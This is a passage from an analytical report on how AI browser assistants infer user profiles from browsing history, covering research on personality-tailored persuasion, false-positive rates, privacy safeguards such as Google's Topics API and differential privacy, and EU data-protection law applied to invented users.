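*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) tested Big Five matching on its own, which none of these three political experiments did, in three studies with 618 people. In the first study, GPT-4 wrote adverts for smartwatches and flu vaccines in versions for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Participants compared the two versions and then took a Big Five questionnaire.

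Matching worked in only one of the four combinations. Conscientious people found the vaccine message written for them more persuasive than less conscientious people did, by 0.66 standard deviations. The smartwatch adverts may have failed because GPT-4 changed the content along with the style. The version for people low in openness mentioned health data and payments, while the one for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art".

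In the later studies, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same product features in both versions, and matching then worked for several traits and topics. They also found that some styles suited a topic regardless of who was reading, such as an outgoing tone for a music festival or a kind one for donations.

These are the best recent results for personality matching, but the first two studies had no generic message for comparison, and participants only gave opinions about the messages. At least in the first study, most participants were young Chinese graduates. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested AI messages that encourage exercise and found that adding Big Five traits did not detectably improve how 90 people rated single messages. People who saw a larger share of messages that used the traits did rate the messages as more personal and appropriate. *Effects of Personality-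 and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites an experiment in which AI-written political adverts were slightly more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality.

People's opinions of a message may also be a poor guide to what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which chatbots with different emotional styles and personalities asked for charitable donations. The style changed how much people trusted the chatbot but did not consistently change how much they gave.

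### Weak predictions shrink the effect

Xu and colleagues matched messages to questionnaire scores. Someone with only a browsing history has to match messages to predicted scores, most of which correlate weakly with the real ones.

If a matched message works better the further a person is from the average, using predicted scores instead of questionnaire scores shrinks the gain in proportion to the correlation between the two, because people are usually less extreme than their predicted scores suggest. At r = 0.3, the difference of 0.66 standard deviations would fall to about 0.20, and an experiment would need about eleven times as many people to detect the effect as it would with questionnaire scores. At r = 0.103, the average correlation from the shopping study with Claude, the difference would fall to 0.07.

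This adjustment doesn't apply to the 2017 Facebook experiments, because those adverts already relied on predicted traits.

Messages tailored to the wrong traits can also do worse than untailored ones. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg tested this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) with two experiments, on 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. The posts, written by people or by GPT-4.5, were aimed at a general audience, at people of the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or at people with the opposite characteristics.

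Matched posts raised more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. The table shows the second experiment's results, along with calculated results for a case where the sender's profile is right for 60% of people, about the share that a correlation of 0.3 gives for one trait.

| Outcome | Matched | Generic | Mismatched | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
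| Persuasiveness of AI-written posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.78 |

Measured by donations, a sender using an unreliable profile would still do slightly better than with a generic post, gaining about 0.15 cents (1.5% of ten cents). But mismatched posts lost much more in people's ratings than matched posts gained, so by that measure the sender would do better to ignore the profile.

The calculation is rough because Caffier and colleagues made the mismatched posts wrong about nearly everything, while a real profile usually gets some details right. They also matched posts to demographics and beliefs, and browsing data predict some of these, such as gender, better than they predict personality.

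### When the profile is wrong

A wrong guess costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent but can do the person much more harm. How often guesses are wrong depends on how common the guessed condition is and how accurate the guessing method is.

Suppose a company wants to know who has coeliac disease, which affects about 1% of people. It uses browsing data to build a flag that catches 90% of the people who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. It then checks 100,000 people.

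| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,800 people flagged, 9,900 are healthy, so 92% of the flags are wrong. Healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a tenth of them produces far more false flags than there are ill people. For half of its flags to be correct, the company would have to wrongly flag fewer than one healthy person in 100.

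The same flag could still help a bakery advertise gluten-free bread. The flagged group contains more than eight times as many people with coeliac disease as a random group of the same size, and the others only see an advert for bread they don't need. An insurer that raised the premiums of everyone flagged would overcharge eleven people for each one who had the disease.

When a condition is rarer, a larger share of the people flagged are false positives. If 10 of a company's 10,000 employees were planning to steal data, and the insider-threat flag were 90% accurate, it would catch nine of them and wrongly flag 999 others.

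People have found wrong labels in their advertising data. Marketing Brew (2021) describes someone whom the mattress company Saatva had classed as a likely buyer because they had searched for the brand, but they had wanted to check the size of a second-hand Saatva mattress they had been given. The National Rifle Association repeatedly showed adverts to two people it had classed as luxury car enthusiasts, though neither was interested in luxury cars or guns.

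Those mistakes were harmless, and the people found out about them. Someone who loses a job offer or pays a higher price because of a wrong inference may never learn the reason, and so has no chance to correct the inference. Even when someone can correct it, a suspicious partner may not believe them.

Profiles written in prose could make such errors harder to notice. A database might store a probability next to a category, but a sentence such as "Probably has coeliac disease" reads the same whether it is true of eleven in twelve of the people described that way or only one in twelve.

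## Which technical safeguards work, and at what cost?

Safeguards can act at any point between a page visit and a finished profile. Early safeguards are the most dependable, since nobody can leak a page that the browser never recorded, but they also remove the data that makes a profile useful. Later ones keep more of that data but rely more on companies keeping their promises.

### Collecting less

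Private windows are the simplest option. Chrome leaves them out of its history, and Firefox doesn't create memories from them. They are less convenient, however, because the browser wipes everything when the session ends, including the history of sites the user would have liked to keep (Akhavani, Kirda and Kharraz, *PriveShield*, 2025).

A private window also protects only the record on the device, because websites can still see what the person does during the session. Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2015), in *Don't let Google know I'm lonely*, tested how quickly search engines pick up a sensitive interest. They sent queries to Google and Bing on subjects such as cancer, bankruptcy and sexual orientation, and repeated a neutral query in between to see whether the adverts beside it changed. In over 98% of cases, the adverts showed that the search engine had picked up the topic, after as few as three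 or four queries on average. Detection rates stayed high for anonymous users. Search advertising has changed since 2015, but even a short session can reveal a sensitive interest.

Excluding sensitive sites from the recorded history keeps the rest of it useful, but the user has to think of those sites in advance, and the stored list of them is itself revealing. For example, a list that includes a debt charity's website suggests that the user visits it.

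A short look-back period doesn't need this foresight. Suppose someone visits that charity's website once a year, on a random day. If a browser builds its first profile from the last 60 days, there is a 16% chance that the visit is included, compared with 2% for the last seven days. But if the browser then updates the profile every week and keeps the results, it will eventually read every page. A short look-back period therefore gives little protection unless old statements also expire.

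### Separating contexts

Each advertising company recognises a browser by its own cookie, a small file containing an identifier, and pairs of companies match their identifiers to combine their data. This lets a news site show an advert for the shoes someone looked at an hour earlier.

PriveShield, a Chrome extension, disrupts the matching by keeping separate sets of cookies and other site data, which Akhavani and colleagues call profiles. (These are containers, not descriptions of the user.) A website gets its own container if any of these is true:

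- The user opened it more than 42 times in the past week.
- The user spent more than about 68 seconds on it, counting only time when the tab was visible.
- The user clicked or typed more than five times on one page, or logged in.

The extension groups other sites by category, such as news or streaming, and puts the rest in a default container. Users can also set up containers by hand. Firefox has a similar feature, Multi-Account Containers, but users have to assign the sites themselves.

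To test the PriveShield extension, the researchers visited 40 online shops and then 37 sites that carry adverts, such as news sites. In an ordinary browser, they found 54 pairs of shop and site in which the site showed an advert for the kind of product sold by the shop. With PriveShield installed, the advert did not appear in 49 of these pairs (91%). That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose pairs in which the advert had appeared on both of two visits. Adverts rotate, so a few might have disappeared on a later visit anyway.

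The extension slowed page loading. The average wait for a server's first response rose from 180 to 202 milliseconds (12%), and the time to finish loading the page after that rose from 2,035 to 2,404 milliseconds (18%). Akhavani and colleagues think users may not notice, but an added third of a second per page on average is not negligible.

PriveShield doesn't stop browser fingerprinting, in which a tracker recognises a browser by its settings and hardware instead of a cookie. It also leaks a little information. Akhavani and colleagues write that it processes everything locally, but it queries Similarweb, a web analytics company, to categorise unfamiliar sites. If that fails, it uses a Google service that analyses the page's text.

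More importantly for AI profiles, the extension separates cookies and site data but not browsing history. An assistant that reads the history would still get the shop and the news site in one list. Chrome's user profiles do separate history, so someone who wants to keep an assistant from combining their work and private browsing would do better to use two profiles.

Some browsers now provide part of this protection without an extension. Partitioned cookies give a tracker a different cookie on each website, so it can't use them to link a person's visits across sites. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found partitioned cookies on half of the 10,000 most popular websites, but 75% still used the older kind that works across sites. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026) reports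 that Brave, Firefox and Safari restrict cross-site tracking by default, while Chrome users mostly have to turn the restrictions on.

### Coarsening: Google's Topics API

A browser can also share only broad subjects with advertisers and keep the history private. Google tried this with the Topics API, a Chrome function that advertising companies could call from a web page. The data and the model stayed on the device, and only a small sample of the profile left it. Broad categories still reveal some information about traits, as the studies of category-only logs found, but they hide much of the detail.

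According to Google's *Topics API for Web*, the function worked as follows:

1. **Record.** When a page contained code that called the function, Chrome noted the site's name. It ignored the rest of the address and the page's content.
2. **Classify.** At the end of each week, Chrome matched the site names to topics such as "Dogs" or "Hotels & Accommodations". People had labelled 50,000 popular sites by hand, and a model on the device labelled the others.
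3. **Rank.** Chrome put topics that advertisers found more useful first, sorted each group by how often the topic came up, and kept the top five.
4. **Answer.** When a company called the function, Chrome returned up to three topics, one for each of the last three weeks. It picked each one at random from that week's top five, but 5% of the time it picked from the whole list instead.
5. **Restrict.** A company could receive a real topic only if its code had been on a site about that topic, visited by the same user, within the last three weeks.

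The Topics API's list had 469 topics, according to an earlier Google overview, and left out subjects such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. Dick, Epasto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* that if a user had fewer than five topics in a week, Chrome added random ones to reach five.

This would have worked quite well for Nadia. Her recipe sites would probably have become a cooking topic, with no mention of gluten. A company with code on the recipe sites but not the railway sites could have learned about the cooking but not about Vienna.

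Google included the ranking in the third step to satisfy advertisers, who had said that topics like "News" were of little use. The ranking probably also made people's top five topics more distinctive, because the widely shared topics that advertisers don't find useful also make people harder to tell apart.

#### Recognising someone by their topics

Topics contain no names, but two websites could compare the topics they received and work out that they had the same visitor. They would learn little from one week of topics, since Google calculated that two sites had only a one-in-five chance of getting the same topic for the same person in a given week.

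The protection weakens over time. Someone with steady interests has the same top five topics every week, and a site they visit weekly receives one of the five each time. If the site is eligible for all five, it receives the full set after about 12 weeks on average. There are about 185 billion ways to choose five topics from 469, so the full set can be distinctive, even though most people's interests cluster around the popular topics.

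*Privacy and Utility Analysis of the Topics API for the Web* describes a simulated re-identification attack on 250,000 users. In the best case for privacy, the attack re-identified 0.4% of them, or about 1,000. Among users with stable interests, watched by companies that pooled their data, it re-identified 57% after 15 weeks and 75% after 30. The API's random topics helped less than Google had hoped, because an attacker can recognise some of them. Of the 349 topics on an earlier list, 42 never came up on any of the million most popular websites, so a company that received one of those could be sure it was random.

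Google researchers were more optimistic in *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (Carey, Dick and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that Topics carried a much lower risk than third-party cookies, which by design identify the same browser on every site, and put the chance of correctly re-identifying a random person below 3%. This is compatible with the less optimistic result, which describes predictable people after months of observation, because a safeguard that protects the average user can still fail a recognisable minority. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024) confirmed on real browsing histories that companies could use topics to recognise people.

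Chrome's three-week limit didn't help against this attack because it applied only to Chrome, and a company could save each week's answer for as long as it liked. Google instead required companies to enrol and promise not to re-identify anyone. Beugin and McDaniel (2025, *Technical Report*) say the legal consequences of breaking that promise are unclear.

#### Why Google retired it

Google began testing Topics in April 2022 and made it generally available in July 2023, expecting to remove third-party cookies from Chrome soon afterwards. It later decided to keep the cookies. On 17 October 2025 it announced that it would retire Topics and most related technologies, citing "low levels of adoption" (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

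Published dates for removing Topics differ because the plan changed. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a message to Chrome developers, Xiao (2025) proposed deprecating Topics in Chrome 144 and removing it in Chrome 150. In June 2026, Xiao split the removal into stages. Chrome 150 would hide the settings and begin refusing requests, and Chrome 152, due in August, would replace the code with an empty stand-in that developers could remove later. Use of Topics had already fallen from about 13% to 4.9% of page loads.

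Topics ended because advertisers had little reason to accept a vague list of interests while cookies still gave them a detailed record, not because of privacy attacks. For advertisers to adopt coarser data, a rule or default setting may need to cut off the detailed record.

### Adding noise

The 5% of random topics is an example of randomised response, a technique researchers developed for surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose a survey asks whether people have searched for help with debt. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

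Someone who has searched for help has a 75% chance of saying yes, compared with 25% for someone who hasn't. A yes is therefore only three times as likely from someone who has searched, and anyone who says yes can attribute it to the coin flip. The survey can still estimate the share for the whole group. If 40% of 10,000 people say yes, the true share is (40% − 25%) × 2 = 30%, give or take about two percentage points.

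Differential privacy turns this into a general guarantee. A method is differentially private if changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718 and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. In the survey the ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

The same calculation works for one week's answer from Topics. A topic in someone's top five comes up with a probability of 0.95/5 + 0.05/469, or about 19%. A topic outside the top five comes up only by chance, with a probability of 0.05/469, or about 1 in 9,380. The ratio is

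(0.95/5 + 0.05/469) ÷ (0.05/469) ≈ 1,783

which corresponds to an ε of about 7.5. This assumes that the company is eligible to receive the topic.

A ratio of 1,783 leaves little room for denial, though rarer topics leave more because a random answer is a more plausible explanation for them.

| Share of people with the topic in their top five | Chance that someone who returns it really has it |
|---|---|
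| 1 in 10 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% |

With 469 topics and five places, the average topic is in the top five of about 1 person in 94, so an advertiser who believed every answer would be right about 95% of the time. Only people with very unusual interests could plausibly claim that an answer was random, and a second answer with the same topic could make even their claim implausible. If a given topic is not in someone's top five, the chance that they return it in two particular weeks is about 1 in 88 million.

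More noise would give better protection, but to bring the ratio down to 3, as in the survey, Chrome would have had to return a random topic 98% of the time. An advertiser would then learn almost nothing about the user. The survey can tolerate noise because it estimates a total, and the errors of 10,000 people largely cancel out. Averaging over many people isn't possible for a personal profile.

Noise therefore works better for statistics about many people than for individual profiles. Grib and colleagues cite work by Ghazi and colleagues showing that two of Google's other advertising tools, which reported totals such as the number of sales after an advert, satisfied differential privacy. Google has retired those tools as well. A browser maker could use the same approach to learn which topics its users' memories cover without collecting any individual's memories.

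### Adding decoys

Decoys leave the real data unchanged and hide it among false data. Beigi and colleagues designed PBooster to defeat the attack that matches the links someone has visited to their Twitter feed. They assumed that an internet provider has already recorded the real visits, so PBooster can only add false ones.

PBooster sorts the links in a history into 20 topics and tries to spread the person's interests more evenly across them while changing the original mix as little as possible. It measures the spread by entropy, which is low when most links concern one topic and highest when all topics are equally common.

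Suppose 80 of someone's 100 links are about football and 20 are about cooking, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Adding 30 links about cooking and 30 about politics raises the entropy to 1.48 bits. PBooster scores the loss of usefulness from 0 to 1 by comparing the old and new mixes of topics, and here the loss is only about 0.05. Football is still the main interest, but the person now looks moderately interested in politics.

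The system takes its decoy links from the simulated browsing of strangers. When Beigi and colleagues tried links from the person's friends, the attack was more successful than with no decoys, because friends share many of the same sources.

PBooster was tested on simulated histories for 1,200 Twitter users, and an attack counted as successful if the right account was among its ten best guesses. The results depended on how many real links the system collected before adding decoys. The table covers histories of 100 links. Its last column shows how clearly a service could still sort users into groups by interest, where 1 is best and 0 means that the groups overlap.

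| Real links collected at a time | Successful attacks | Quality of interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 0.48 |
| 25 | 15% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.76 |

Larger batches improved both privacy and usefulness, but the user has to wait longer for protection. If someone obtains the history before a batch is complete, the latest links have no decoys around them.

Carelessly chosen decoys add more overhead and give less protection. The existing tool ISPPolluter would add about 20,000 random links a day for someone who visits 100 sites and makes 200 requests. It still failed to stop the attack, and it made all users look alike, which would have left services with no basis for personalisation. Mac Aonghusa and Leith also doubt that noise alone protects searches, because the search engines they tested adapted within a few queries whenever the topic changed.

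Even good decoys hide who someone is better than what they did. The visit to the debt charity stays in the record, where an attacker who already knows whose record it is can find it. Decoys in a browser's own history would also mislead its assistant, which might save a memory of an interest in politics that the user doesn't have. In the tests on network traffic, decoys for research agents had a similar drawback and modest benefits.

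### Processing locally

Running the model on the device keeps pages away from AI companies but usually requires a smaller model. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a Firefox extension that suggests better searches without sending the user's activity to a server.

The system has two parts. The first is a small neural network that predicts what the user will do next, such as opening a result or rewording the search. It was trained on the AOL search records that exposed Thelma Arnold, and it adjusts itself whenever the user accepts or rejects a suggestion. The second is a language model with about 2.7 billion parameters that turns the prediction into a sentence of advice, so it doesn't have to interpret the whole history itself.

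Eighteen people aged 21 to 32 used the extension for three weeks, with suggestions switched off in the first week. The personalised network correctly predicted their next action 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the better of two general versions. After the suggestions began, the average search session fell from 6.8 to 5.2 queries, and people accepted 36.4% of the suggestions.

These results show that personalisation on the device can work, but there was no control group. Participants may have searched differently in later weeks for other reasons, such as having different tasks. Zerhoudi and Granitzer also compared the system only with its own general versions, so they did not measure how much quality is lost relative to a large model on a server. The earlier tests on invented smart-home users suggest that small models get more details wrong.

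Running the model on the user's own computer can also be slow. On an Apple laptop with 32 GB of memory, it wrote about nine tokens a second, so a 40-token suggestion would take more than four seconds. Many people have less powerful computers. Searches also still go to the search engine, which can build its own profile from them.

### Protecting data on a server

When a task needs a larger model than the device can run, a server has to read the data. Protected hardware can limit who else reads it. The server's processor sets aside an area of memory that the server's operator and other software on the machine are not supposed to be able to open. Before sending anything, the user's device gets from the processor a signed fingerprint of the program running in that area. If the fingerprint matches that of a published program that outsiders have inspected, the device encrypts the data so that only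 that program can read it.

ObliviAd, a 2012 design cited by Mac Aonghusa and Leith, used secure hardware to choose adverts without revealing the user's interests to the advertising company. In a browser assistant, the same arrangement would let the user's software check that the provider is not looking at page titles, rather than rely on the provider's promise.

The check shows which program is running, but not whether the program has mistakes, and users still have to trust the processor's maker and the people who inspected the code. It also doesn't protect data the program sends elsewhere. If a protected server wrote Nadia's memories but an outside model answered her questions, that model would still receive the memory about bread. The burden falls mostly on the company running the program, which has to publish its code and can't examine users' data when something goes wrong.

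Keeping data for a shorter time is cheaper and works with ordinary servers. For someone who browses at a steady rate, a service that deletes page data after seven days holds about 1/78 as much as one that keeps it for 18 months, which leaves less for a thief or a court order to obtain. But users usually can't verify that data was deleted, and a company may delete the pages while keeping the conclusions it drew from them, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

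### Controls on the finished profile

The last safeguard, applied after the model has written its statements, is usually a filter for sensitive topics. Firefox applies one to both pages and finished memories. These filters often miss proxies, which are innocent-looking facts that point to a sensitive one, such as Nadia's memory about bread.

Several proxies together reveal much more than one. About 1% of people have coeliac disease. To use invented ratios, if an interest in gluten-free baking were 20 times as common among them as among others, a person with that interest would have about a 17% chance of having the disease. If an interest in iron supplements were also five times as common among them, and the two interests were otherwise unrelated, a person with both would have about a 50% chance.

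| What the profile contains | Chance of coeliac disease |
|---|---|
| Neither statement | About 1% |
| Iron supplements only | 5% |
| Gluten-free baking only | 17% |
| Both | 50% |

A filter could reasonably allow either statement alone, but together they imply a diagnosis that is right half the time. Advertising has the same problem. Chen and colleagues note in their study of Facebook adverts that Meta removed advertisers' options for targeting sensitive categories in 2022, but their language model could still infer some users' party preference from the adverts those users saw.

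A better filter would check what a stranger could infer from the whole profile. That check is harder to get right, and running it on a remote server would require sending the whole profile there. It would also remove more of the useful statements. The bread memory is Nadia's most helpful one, and blocking everything that might hint at an illness would block most of what an assistant could know about food.

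Deleting profile statements after a set period limits how long a mistake or a secret can cause harm. This suits plans better than habits. "Plans night train trip to Vienna" is no longer useful a month after the trip, but a skier's interest returns every winter, and a short expiry period would erase it each summer. A browser could set a different period for each kind of statement, though it would have to classify the statements correctly first.

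If someone deletes a page from their history, the browser should also recheck every statement that relied on it. To do this, it has to store a list of sources with each statement, as Firefox has begun to do for browsing sessions. Nadia's memory about Vienna is based on exactly three records, so deleting one should delete the memory under a strict three-record rule. The bread memory is based on five and would survive, even if the deleted page was the only one that mentioned gluten. It is safest to rewrite each affected statement from the remaining records.

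The list of sources needs protection too. If it contains page titles, it becomes a second browsing history that the user may not know about. It is safer to use reference numbers that mean nothing once the page is gone.

Deleting data from a device does not delete copies that have already been sent elsewhere. Chrome users could remove individual topics or clear their history to reduce what the Topics API returned, but advertisers could keep the topics they had already received.

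## Which laws govern these profiles?

In the European Union, a profile inferred from browsing is personal data, and it gets extra protection if it hints at health, religion, politics or sexuality. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection comes mostly from state laws such as California's and from the FTC's power to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. Lawmakers in both places mainly had in mind companies that keep people's data on their own servers, so the rules are harder to apply when the profile is stored on the user's device.

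### Profiling under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (European Union, 2016), defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, finances, health, interests and behaviour. The term covers predictions as well as descriptions, according to Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide. Inferring "Plans night train trip to Vienna" from a list of page titles is therefore profiling, even though it concerns an interest rather than a personality trait. Sorting the same titles by date is not profiling, because it doesn't evaluate the person.

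The GDPR allows most profiling, subject to conditions. The controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't outweigh. It must explain what it does with the data, and people can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and object to its use.

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The rule would apply to an insurer that let software raise the premium of everyone flagged for coeliac disease, but not to an assistant that suggests a bakery.

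### When an inference counts as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most useful exception for a browser maker is the person's explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not an exception. Financial data are not on the list, so a record of a visit to a page about debt gets only ordinary protection.

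In August 2022 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that Article 9 also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data (case C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The court rejected a narrower reading, which would have required a more direct link between the data and a person's health or sex life, because it would weaken the protection.

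The CJEU applied similar reasoning to web browsing in July 2023 (case C-252/21). Facebook's owner, Meta, had recorded users' visits to other websites and linked them to their accounts. The judges held that a visit can reveal sensitive information even if the user types nothing into the site. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. Visiting a site also doesn't make the visit public, so companies can't rely on the exception for data that people have published themselves.

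In October 2024 the court went further in C-21/23, a case about an online pharmacy. Against its Advocate General's advice, it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* explains. A customer might have been buying for someone else, but the court required only a reasonable probability that the medicines were for the customer's own use.

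Lawyers can read these rulings broadly or narrowly. The broad reading makes nearly every browsing history sensitive, because someone could deduce something about health or politics from almost any month of it. The narrow reading requires a fairly strong deduction. A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, whereas an interest in gluten-free baking pointed to coeliac disease only 17% of the time in the earlier invented example. The judges wrote only that site visits "may, in certain cases" reveal sensitive facts, and left the assessment to the German court. *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, a legal commentary, criticises the ruling for giving little guidance on how to make that assessment.

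The broad reading is closer to what the court has written, but it needs some limit. Otherwise, a supermarket receipt would also count as sensitive data. The court has not said how probable a deduction must be.

### Reading and storing data on a person's device

The rule behind cookie banners comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(3) requires a person's consent before anyone stores information on their device or accesses information already there. The main exception covers what is strictly necessary for an online service that the person explicitly requested. The CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. The rule covers the trackers that Oliveira and colleagues found in AI chat services.

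Keeping a profile on the device does not necessarily avoid this rule. In 2024 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said the rule covers information produced on the device once software makes it available to someone else. The Board also considers a company to be storing information when its software instructs the device to create it. On that view, saving a file of memories needs consent or the exception for a requested service, even if only the user ever opens the file.

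Someone who switches on a memory feature has asked for it, so the exception would probably cover the file. The exception would be a weak defence for a browser that built profiles by default or reused them to choose adverts. One could reasonably object that the rule shouldn't apply here at all, because it is meant to keep outsiders out of people's devices, whereas a browser is the user's own tool and people don't expect a consent banner before it saves their ordinary history.

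### Adverts and artificial intelligence

Under Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show users adverts based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories, even if they consent. Article 28 also bans all adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a child.

An online platform, however, is a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network. A browser assistant that answers one person in private isn't an online platform, so only the GDPR and the ePrivacy rule would restrict its adverts. The ban would still apply to a social network that obtained the assistant's profile.

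The EU's AI Act restricts some uses of personality inferred from browsing, though it does not prohibit the inference itself. It bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans some forms of social scoring, where a score based on behaviour or predicted personality leads to unfair treatment.

Software that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act if it is used in certain areas, including hiring, monitoring workers and credit scoring. The insider-threat software that turns employees' browsing into Big Five scores would probably be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment in force since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

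### Mozilla's legal grounds, applied to Nadia

Suppose Nadia lives in Paris and Mozilla offers Smart Window there. Mozilla's privacy notice lists two legal grounds for creating memories. Mozilla relies on consent when users ask Smart Window to remember something or deliberately give it information. It also relies on its legitimate interest in offering extra features and a more personalised experience. Nadia never told the assistant about Vienna or bread. Firefox inferred both from pages she visited, so legitimate interest appears to be the ground for both memories.

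According to the CJEU, a company that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions:

1. **It has a legitimate interest and tells people what it is.** Mozilla names its interest in the notice, and the judges accepted that improving a product can count.
2. **It needs the data for that purpose.** Mozilla fails this test if something less intrusive would work just as well. A model on Nadia's laptop would keep her page titles away from Mozilla's server. Mozilla could reply that small models make more mistakes, though the tests described earlier disagree on how much model size matters.
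3. **The person's rights do not outweigh the interest.** This depends partly on what the person could reasonably expect.

Meta's personalised advertising failed the third test. The judges held that people who use a free social network can't reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised adverts without their consent. They also noted that the tracking was extensive and could make people feel constantly watched.

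Mozilla has a stronger case for relying on legitimate interest. Nadia chose to turn on Smart Window, the feature's notice lists no advertising purpose for memories, and she can delete them. But the first run can also include pages she visited before she turned it on, which the reviewer of the beta clearly hadn't expected. So legitimate interest probably covers a memory based on what Nadia read about Vienna after turning the feature on, but it is doubtful for older pages.

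The bread memory is a harder case. If it reveals something about Nadia's health, legitimate interest is not enough and Mozilla needs her explicit consent. Under C-252/21, neither accuracy nor intention matters, so this holds even if Nadia does not have coeliac disease, and even though Mozilla told its model to avoid health topics. Mozilla's best argument is that liking a kind of bread does not reveal an illness.

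Mozilla's notice raises the same difficulty with its example of inferring "an interest in veganism" from someone's searches and chats. Article 9 protects philosophical beliefs, and in 2020 a British employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as one under British equality law. But a search for vegan restaurants doesn't show whether the person holds that belief, has an allergy or is taking a friend to dinner.

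Sending page titles in batches could also bring harmless titles under the prohibition. The judges in the Meta case held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A title such as "What your results mean" could get past Firefox's word filter and reach the server in a batch with 99 harmless ones. The filter helps Mozilla legally because it shows that Mozilla tries to separate the data first, but it is unclear how good such a filter has to be.

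Mozilla could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for explicit consent before the first run and warning on the same screen that page titles may reveal health, beliefs or sexuality.

### Who is responsible when the model runs on the user's machine

The GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so Nadia has no duties under it when she keeps a profile of herself or a diary about her neighbours. The exemption is narrow. In 2003 the CJEU refused it to a Swedish woman who had described her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 the court denied it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

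The household exemption covers the user, not companies. According to the GDPR's introduction, the law still applies to controllers who provide the means for household processing. Whether a program's maker is a controller depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's server writes the memories | Mozilla |
| The user connects Smart Window to another company's model | That company for the data it receives, and possibly Mozilla for the design |
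| A company's software runs a model on the user's machine and sends nothing back | Disputed |
| The user writes a program and runs an open model on it | Nobody, as long as the use stays personal |

In the disputed case, the company can argue that it only supplied a tool, just as a firm that sells filing cabinets is not responsible for the files, and that the GDPR only encourages software producers to build in privacy. The opposing argument is that the company determined the purposes and means of the processing, because it decided which pages the model reads, what it looks for and how long the statements last. The CJEU held in 2018, in cases about Facebook pages and Jehovah's Witnesses, that an organisation can be jointly responsible for data it never sees.

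The second argument is more convincing for a browser that writes profiles according to its maker's prompts and updates itself. It is much weaker for the maker of a general-purpose language model, who doesn't know that Nadia is using it on her history. Even if a company were responsible, it could do little about an individual's request to see or correct a profile, since it would have no copy. Its duties would mostly concern the design, such as safe default settings and a delete button that works.

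### Rights of people in someone else's profile

Daniel's invented profile contains the line "Recently separated from Laura Brandt". As long as he keeps it to himself, the household exemption applies and Laura has no rights against him under the GDPR. She would have those rights if he published it or used it at work.

Laura has stronger rights against a company whose server processes her name. Under C-252/21, Article 9 protects sensitive information about "any other natural person" as well as the user, and Daniel's consent does not count as hers. The line about the separation also resembles the Lithuanian declarations, because the name of a former partner indicates the sexual orientation of both people. In that case anyone online could read the names, which made the intrusion far more serious, but the ruling on what counts as sensitive did not depend on how many people could read them.

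Under the GDPR, the company should tell Laura that it has her data, unless that would take disproportionate effort. She could demand a copy, object, or ask for deletion. In practice she would get very little, because she doesn't know that the profile exists, and a company that deletes titles after processing would have nothing left to find. The GDPR also doesn't require a company to keep or collect extra data just to identify her. If the profile is on Daniel's laptop, her only realistic option is to ask Daniel.

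For these reasons, the most effective protection for people like Laura is a rule against storing their names. Firefox's instruction not to store private people's names protects her more than her right of access does, provided the model follows it.

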